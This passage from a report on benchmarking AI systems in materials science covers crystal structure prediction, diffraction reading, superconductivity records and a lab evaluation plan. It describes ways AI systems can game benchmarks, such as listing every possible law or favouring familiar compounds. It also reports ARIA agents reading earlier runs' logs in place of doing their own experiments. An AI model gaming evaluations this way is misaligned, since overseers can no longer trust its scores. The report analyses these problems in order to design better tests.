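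The experts were much better than the models at judging which questions they could answer correctly. Their accuracy was about 80% on questions they considered predictable and 5% on those they thought only an experiment could answer. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% even when they were very confident. Suppose a laboratory has 100 possible experiments and an expert considers 20 of them predictable. At those rates, the expert would be right on 16 of the 20 and 4 of the other 80, so the laboratory could reasonably postpone the 20 and use its furnaces for the rest. A model that was right on 25 of the 100 would score higher but be less useful, because nobody could tell which 25.

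An average over several sciences can also hide differences that matter in one of them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5.2 overall (23.0% to 20.6%) but lower in chemistry (15.7% to 19.0%).

Using recent papers protects *SciPredict* from contamination only for a while, because developers may train later models on those papers. Its labels come from published results, which include few failures, so a model that always predicted success could do better on this test than it would in a laboratory. Abram adds that a test based on published papers can penalise a system for correcting a mistake in one of them.

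MaCBench, a set of more than 1,000 questions about chemistry and materials, includes images such as photographs of equipment, diffraction patterns and drawings of crystals. In the original tests, models recognised laboratory equipment well but had trouble with spatial reasoning and questions that took several steps. They also did better on crystal structures that appear more often on the internet, which suggests they were partly relying on memory. Those tests used models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

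### Pattern-reading benchmarks

Diffraction benchmarks suit the narrower decision of whether to trust a system to analyze a new pattern. Systems can still improve on these benchmarks. The best agent recovered 69% of the structures on pXRD-Bench, and the best model averaged 81 out of 100 on XRD-Bench's complete analyses. However, the most relevant test for a laboratory uses patterns from its own instruments and the kinds of compounds it makes.

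Periodic Neon shows the advantage of specialising, but its result is difficult to interpret. 机器之心 reports that Periodic Labs trained the model on data from its own laboratory. If the company's benchmark uses diffraction patterns from the same instruments, a good score may partly reflect training on their peak shapes and backgrounds. The model would still be useful to Periodic Labs, but a laboratory with another diffractometer would need to run its own test before relying on it.

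None of these benchmarks tests whether a system can propose a worthwhile material or write a recipe for it. This omission matters to a laboratory that wants AI to direct its research, but not to one that uses AI only to read patterns.

### Blind tests of crystal structure prediction

Blind tests avoid Abram's dilemma because the answer exists but isn't public. The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, which maintains the main database of organic crystal structures, has organised such tests since 1999. Crystallographers who have solved a new structure agree to share it with the organisers and delay publishing it. Entrants receive a diagram of the molecule and predict how copies of it pack together in the crystal. They return a long list of candidate structures, ranked from most to least likely.

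After the deadline, the organisers compare the candidates with the experimental structure. Software tries to overlay a cluster of neighbouring molecules from a predicted crystal on the corresponding cluster from the real one. If the two agree within set tolerances, the prediction is a match. The match's rank on the list also matters, because a chemist can follow up a few candidates but not a thousand.

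The seventh test had seven targets, including a small agrochemical, a copper complex and a very flexible drug candidate, and the organisers published the results in 2024. Many groups found the known structures of the agrochemical, but few succeeded with the more complex targets. Two groups predicted disorder in a crystal, which nobody had done in a blind test before. In a separate exercise, entrants used a poor-quality powder diffraction pattern to help find a structure, and some succeeded.

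The seventh test also separated generating candidates from ranking them. In the ranking part, every group received the same sets of structures, so a group that had failed to generate the right crystal could still show that it could recognise that crystal. DFT methods generally agreed with experiment to within their expected errors. For the drug candidate, they consistently rated a structure as more stable than any form chemists had made. A more stable form may therefore exist. If it does, an entrant who ranked it first would have lost marks for a correct prediction, because the secret answers include only forms that people have found so far.

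Another way to test models on answers they have not seen is to have them predict future events. *Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities* describes a test that compared models' design ideas for 2026 Formula 1 cars with the innovations teams revealed before the season. The best model, GPT-5.2, matched 10 of 40 innovations, but it submitted 166 ideas. If checking each idea had required a furnace run, the wrong ones would have wasted lab time. A blind test should therefore limit how many ideas each system can submit or report how many it submitted.

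The Cambridge tests cover molecular crystals, and entrants don't have to make anything. For inorganic powders, the closest equivalent is the A-Lab's record on targets that had not been reported before, but the A-Lab team chose those targets and judged the products itself. In a blind version, someone outside the team would choose the targets and judge the products.

### The highest superconducting temperature

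A superconductor is a material whose electrical resistance falls to exactly zero below a certain temperature, called the critical temperature. Cubuk proposes measuring Periodic Labs' progress by the highest critical temperature of any superconductor it has made. In the interview published by The Cognitive Revolution, he gave the record at ambient pressure as "135 Kelvin or so" and said the company would easily know it was doing well if it passed that number.

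The record has risen since then. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues report superconductivity at 151 K (−122 °C) in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+ via pressure quench*. According to Science News (2026), the previous record was 133 K, set in 1993. The team squeezed a mercury–copper oxide between diamonds, cooled it and quickly released the pressure, which left the material in a state that normally exists only under pressure. That state lasts at least three days at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, according to Dumé (2026) in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*. As of late November 2026, nobody had confirmed a room-temperature superconductor, according to Naru News' *What is superconductivity?*

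The record is an attractive yardstick because it is one number that anyone can understand, and a new record cannot be in the training data if the material doesn't exist yet. A large improvement would also be valuable in itself. Fedus said that a superconductor working at 200 K would change how people see the universe, even before anyone made a product from it.

The main weakness is that records are rare. Slides from the National Academies give 23.2 K in 1973, 93 K in 1987, 133 K in 1993 and 151 K in 2026 as examples of advances at ambient pressure. *Investigation on Record Ambient-Pressure Superconductivity via Pressure Quenching* reports that between the last two, the big gains came only under extreme pressure, such as more than 200 K in hydrogen-rich compounds at about 1.5 million atmospheres. After 1993, the whole field took 33 years to set one new record. An AI laboratory that set records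 at ten times that rate would still have a 74% chance of setting none in a given year, so a year without a record is almost no evidence that the system has failed to improve.

The target can also change for reasons unrelated to the system. A 140 K superconductor would have beaten the record in 2025 but would not now, because a known compound treated in a new way has since reached 151 K. A model that only proposes new compounds could not have found that result.

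A laboratory can get more frequent feedback by measuring how well its system predicts critical temperatures. Before each synthesis, the system would predict whether the product will superconduct and at what temperature. The laboratory would score the error over every sample it makes, including those that do not superconduct. This score could improve for years before anyone broke a record. A system could inflate the score by choosing only familiar compounds, so the laboratory should report results for new chemical families separately.

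### LK-99 and a misleading drop in resistance

Cubuk also said that measured properties are hard to hack, but they can still mislead. In July 2023, researchers in South Korea wrongly claimed that LK-99, a lead phosphate with copper in place of some of its lead, was a superconductor at ambient pressure up to about 127 °C (400 K). Their evidence included a sharp drop in resistance near 105 °C and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet. By Periodic Labs' measure, a result of 400 K would have almost tripled the record.

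Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised the temperature at which LK-99's resistance dropped, because copper sulfide, a by-product of the LK-99 recipe, changes its crystal structure at about 104 °C. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences then measured copper sulfide alone and found a similar drop in resistance. The drop came at a different temperature on heating than on cooling, as often happens when a crystal changes structure, and the resistance never reached zero. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart later grew crystals of LK-99 without the sulfide and found that they were insulators. Ordinary magnetism could explain why LK-99 partially floated.

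The instruments had correctly recorded a drop in resistance, but researchers attributed it to the wrong phase and the wrong cause. A diffraction pattern can help prevent this mistake by revealing the copper sulfide, as it did in the sample that Yadav and colleagues analysed. An AI system rewarded for every sharp drop in resistance could have learned to make copper sulfide.

The 151 K record also relies on a drop in resistance. Science News reports that the researchers did not confirm zero resistance, but that the finding is credible because of what physicists already know about the material. The compound superconducts at 133 K without the pressure treatment, so a somewhat higher temperature is plausible. LK-99 had no earlier evidence of superconductivity to support its claim. A grader for superconductivity should therefore require more than a drop in resistance. The criteria could include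 zero resistance within the instrument's limits, expulsion of a magnetic field from a large share of the sample, and separate measurements of any impurity that might produce the same signal.

### ARIA's artificial worlds

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has tried to test scientific skill without a physical laboratory. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, built five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden laws that differ from those on Earth. An AI system has up to 24 hours to discover the laws using simulated instruments. Because the laws are invented and the details are secret, the system cannot look up the answers or remember them from training.

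GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither model found more than three in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds, so models can still improve on the benchmark. However, the scoring is generous because it counts the best of three runs in each world. A model that found one, two and four laws would score four, although its average would be 2.3. The benchmark also doesn't penalise wrong laws, so a system could raise its score by listing every law it can generate. Rowstron and Chadha plan to address this in a later version.

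A second task is closer to materials research. The system has to choose the amounts of 40 ingredients in an alloy, and each simulated experiment returns noisy readings of the alloy's conductivity, hardness, thermal stability and resistance to corrosion. The first 15 experiments don't affect the score, but each one after that reduces it. The final choice is scored without noise, so a lucky reading doesn't raise the score.

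Anyone who tracks the "best so far" in physical tests should measure the winner again and report only the new reading. Suppose 20 materials all have a true quality of 70, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 20 readings will be about 79 on average, even though none of the materials is better than the others.

The alloy task also shows why an evaluation should report how many experiments each model uses. When the models could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. At the A-Lab's pace of 21 samples a day, 159 experiments would take more than a week, and 35 would take less than two days.

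In some early runs, the agents could see logs left by previous attempts, and some read those logs instead of doing their own experiments. Rowstron and Chadha regard this as sensible behaviour for a system looking for evidence, but it meant that the runs were no longer independent, so they then isolated the runs from one another. A real laboratory needs the same precaution because it keeps old notebooks and patterns on shared drives.

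The benchmark can show whether a system plans experiments well and revises its ideas. It leaves out damp powders, unknown phases and ambiguous measurements, so a laboratory would still have to test separately how the system handles them.

### A plan for one laboratory

Imagine a laboratory that is looking for new magnetic oxides and has $100,000 a year for evaluation. It owns furnaces and pays the hourly rates given in the previous section. It wants to know whether its AI system is getting better at reading patterns and at writing recipes. No single test can answer both questions often enough, so it uses three:

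| Test | Frequency | Size | Cost per round | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patterns | Weekly | 100 problems | $100 | $5,200 |
| Weighed mixtures | Monthly | 12 mixtures | $840 | $10,080 |
| Blind syntheses | Quarterly | 10 targets for each of two systems | $17,540 | $70,160 |
| Repeats and extra measurements | As needed | About 16 samples | | $14,560 |

The $100 for simulated patterns is an assumed price for running the model. A mixture costs about $70, mostly for half an hour of a technician's time. A blind synthesis costs $877: $127 for preparation, $5 for a scan, $105 for an hour of electron microscopy and $640 for two specialists to spend two hours each on the results.

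The weekly test helps the team decide whether to keep a change to its software. The problems are new each week and use oxides that do not appear in public databases. The old version, the new version and a model that sees only the chemical formula all attempt the same problems. The simulated patterns include the background and peak shapes of the laboratory's own instrument. The team varies the number of phases from one to five. Abram recommends this kind of adjustable difficulty because it can show where a system starts to fail.

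The monthly test checks whether the software can label routine samples without a specialist. A technician who does not work on the AI weighs out 12 mixtures of three to five oxides and keeps the recipes secret. Some mixtures contain only 2–5% of one phase, one contains glass, and one contains oxides of neighbouring metals. Four have the same recipe every month. Abram warns that test questions from different months can differ in difficulty, and these four mixtures help the team tell such differences from a real change in the system.

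For the quarterly test, an outside chemist chooses ten targets. Four are compounds that the chemist's colleagues have made but not yet published, so a working recipe exists. The other six are predicted compounds that nobody has reported making. The current system and last year's version each write one recipe per target. Staff run the 20 recipes in random order without knowing which system wrote them, and the two specialists interpret the products independently. Before the first synthesis, the team decides whether a disordered version of a target counts as a success. The specialists can also judge a result inconclusive.

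One quarter's results will rarely show which system is better. Suppose the current system makes seven of the ten targets and the old one makes four, with four targets that only the current system made and one that only the old system made. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would happen 37.5% of the time. If the same pattern continued for four quarters, the split would be 16 to 4, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. But the laboratory would have to keep testing the same two versions all year, even if it had newer ones.

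The tests will sometimes disagree, and the pattern of disagreement can help to find the cause:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated score rises, but mixture score does not | The system has learned the simulator's peculiarities | Compare the simulated patterns with real scans and correct the differences |
| Both of those scores rise, but syntheses do not improve | The system reads patterns better but writes no better recipes | Find out why the recipes failed before improving the pattern reader further |
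| Only the syntheses improve | The recipes are better, or the system was lucky | Repeat the successful syntheses and wait for another quarter |
| Mixture score falls with no change to the software | The powders have changed or the instrument has drifted | Rescan a stored mixture that the software used to get right |
| All scores rise, but the specialists disagree more often | The system favours products that are hard to interpret | Measure the disputed samples by another method, such as neutron diffraction |

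The second result could easily cause an argument, because a year of rising weekly scores looks like progress. It is progress if the laboratory bought the system to save its specialists' time. If it bought the system to find magnetic oxides, the team should give more weight to the blind syntheses and look separately at the four targets known to be possible. Failures on those four suggest a problem with the recipes, whereas failures on the other six may only mean that the compounds cannot exist under the conditions the laboratory can produce.
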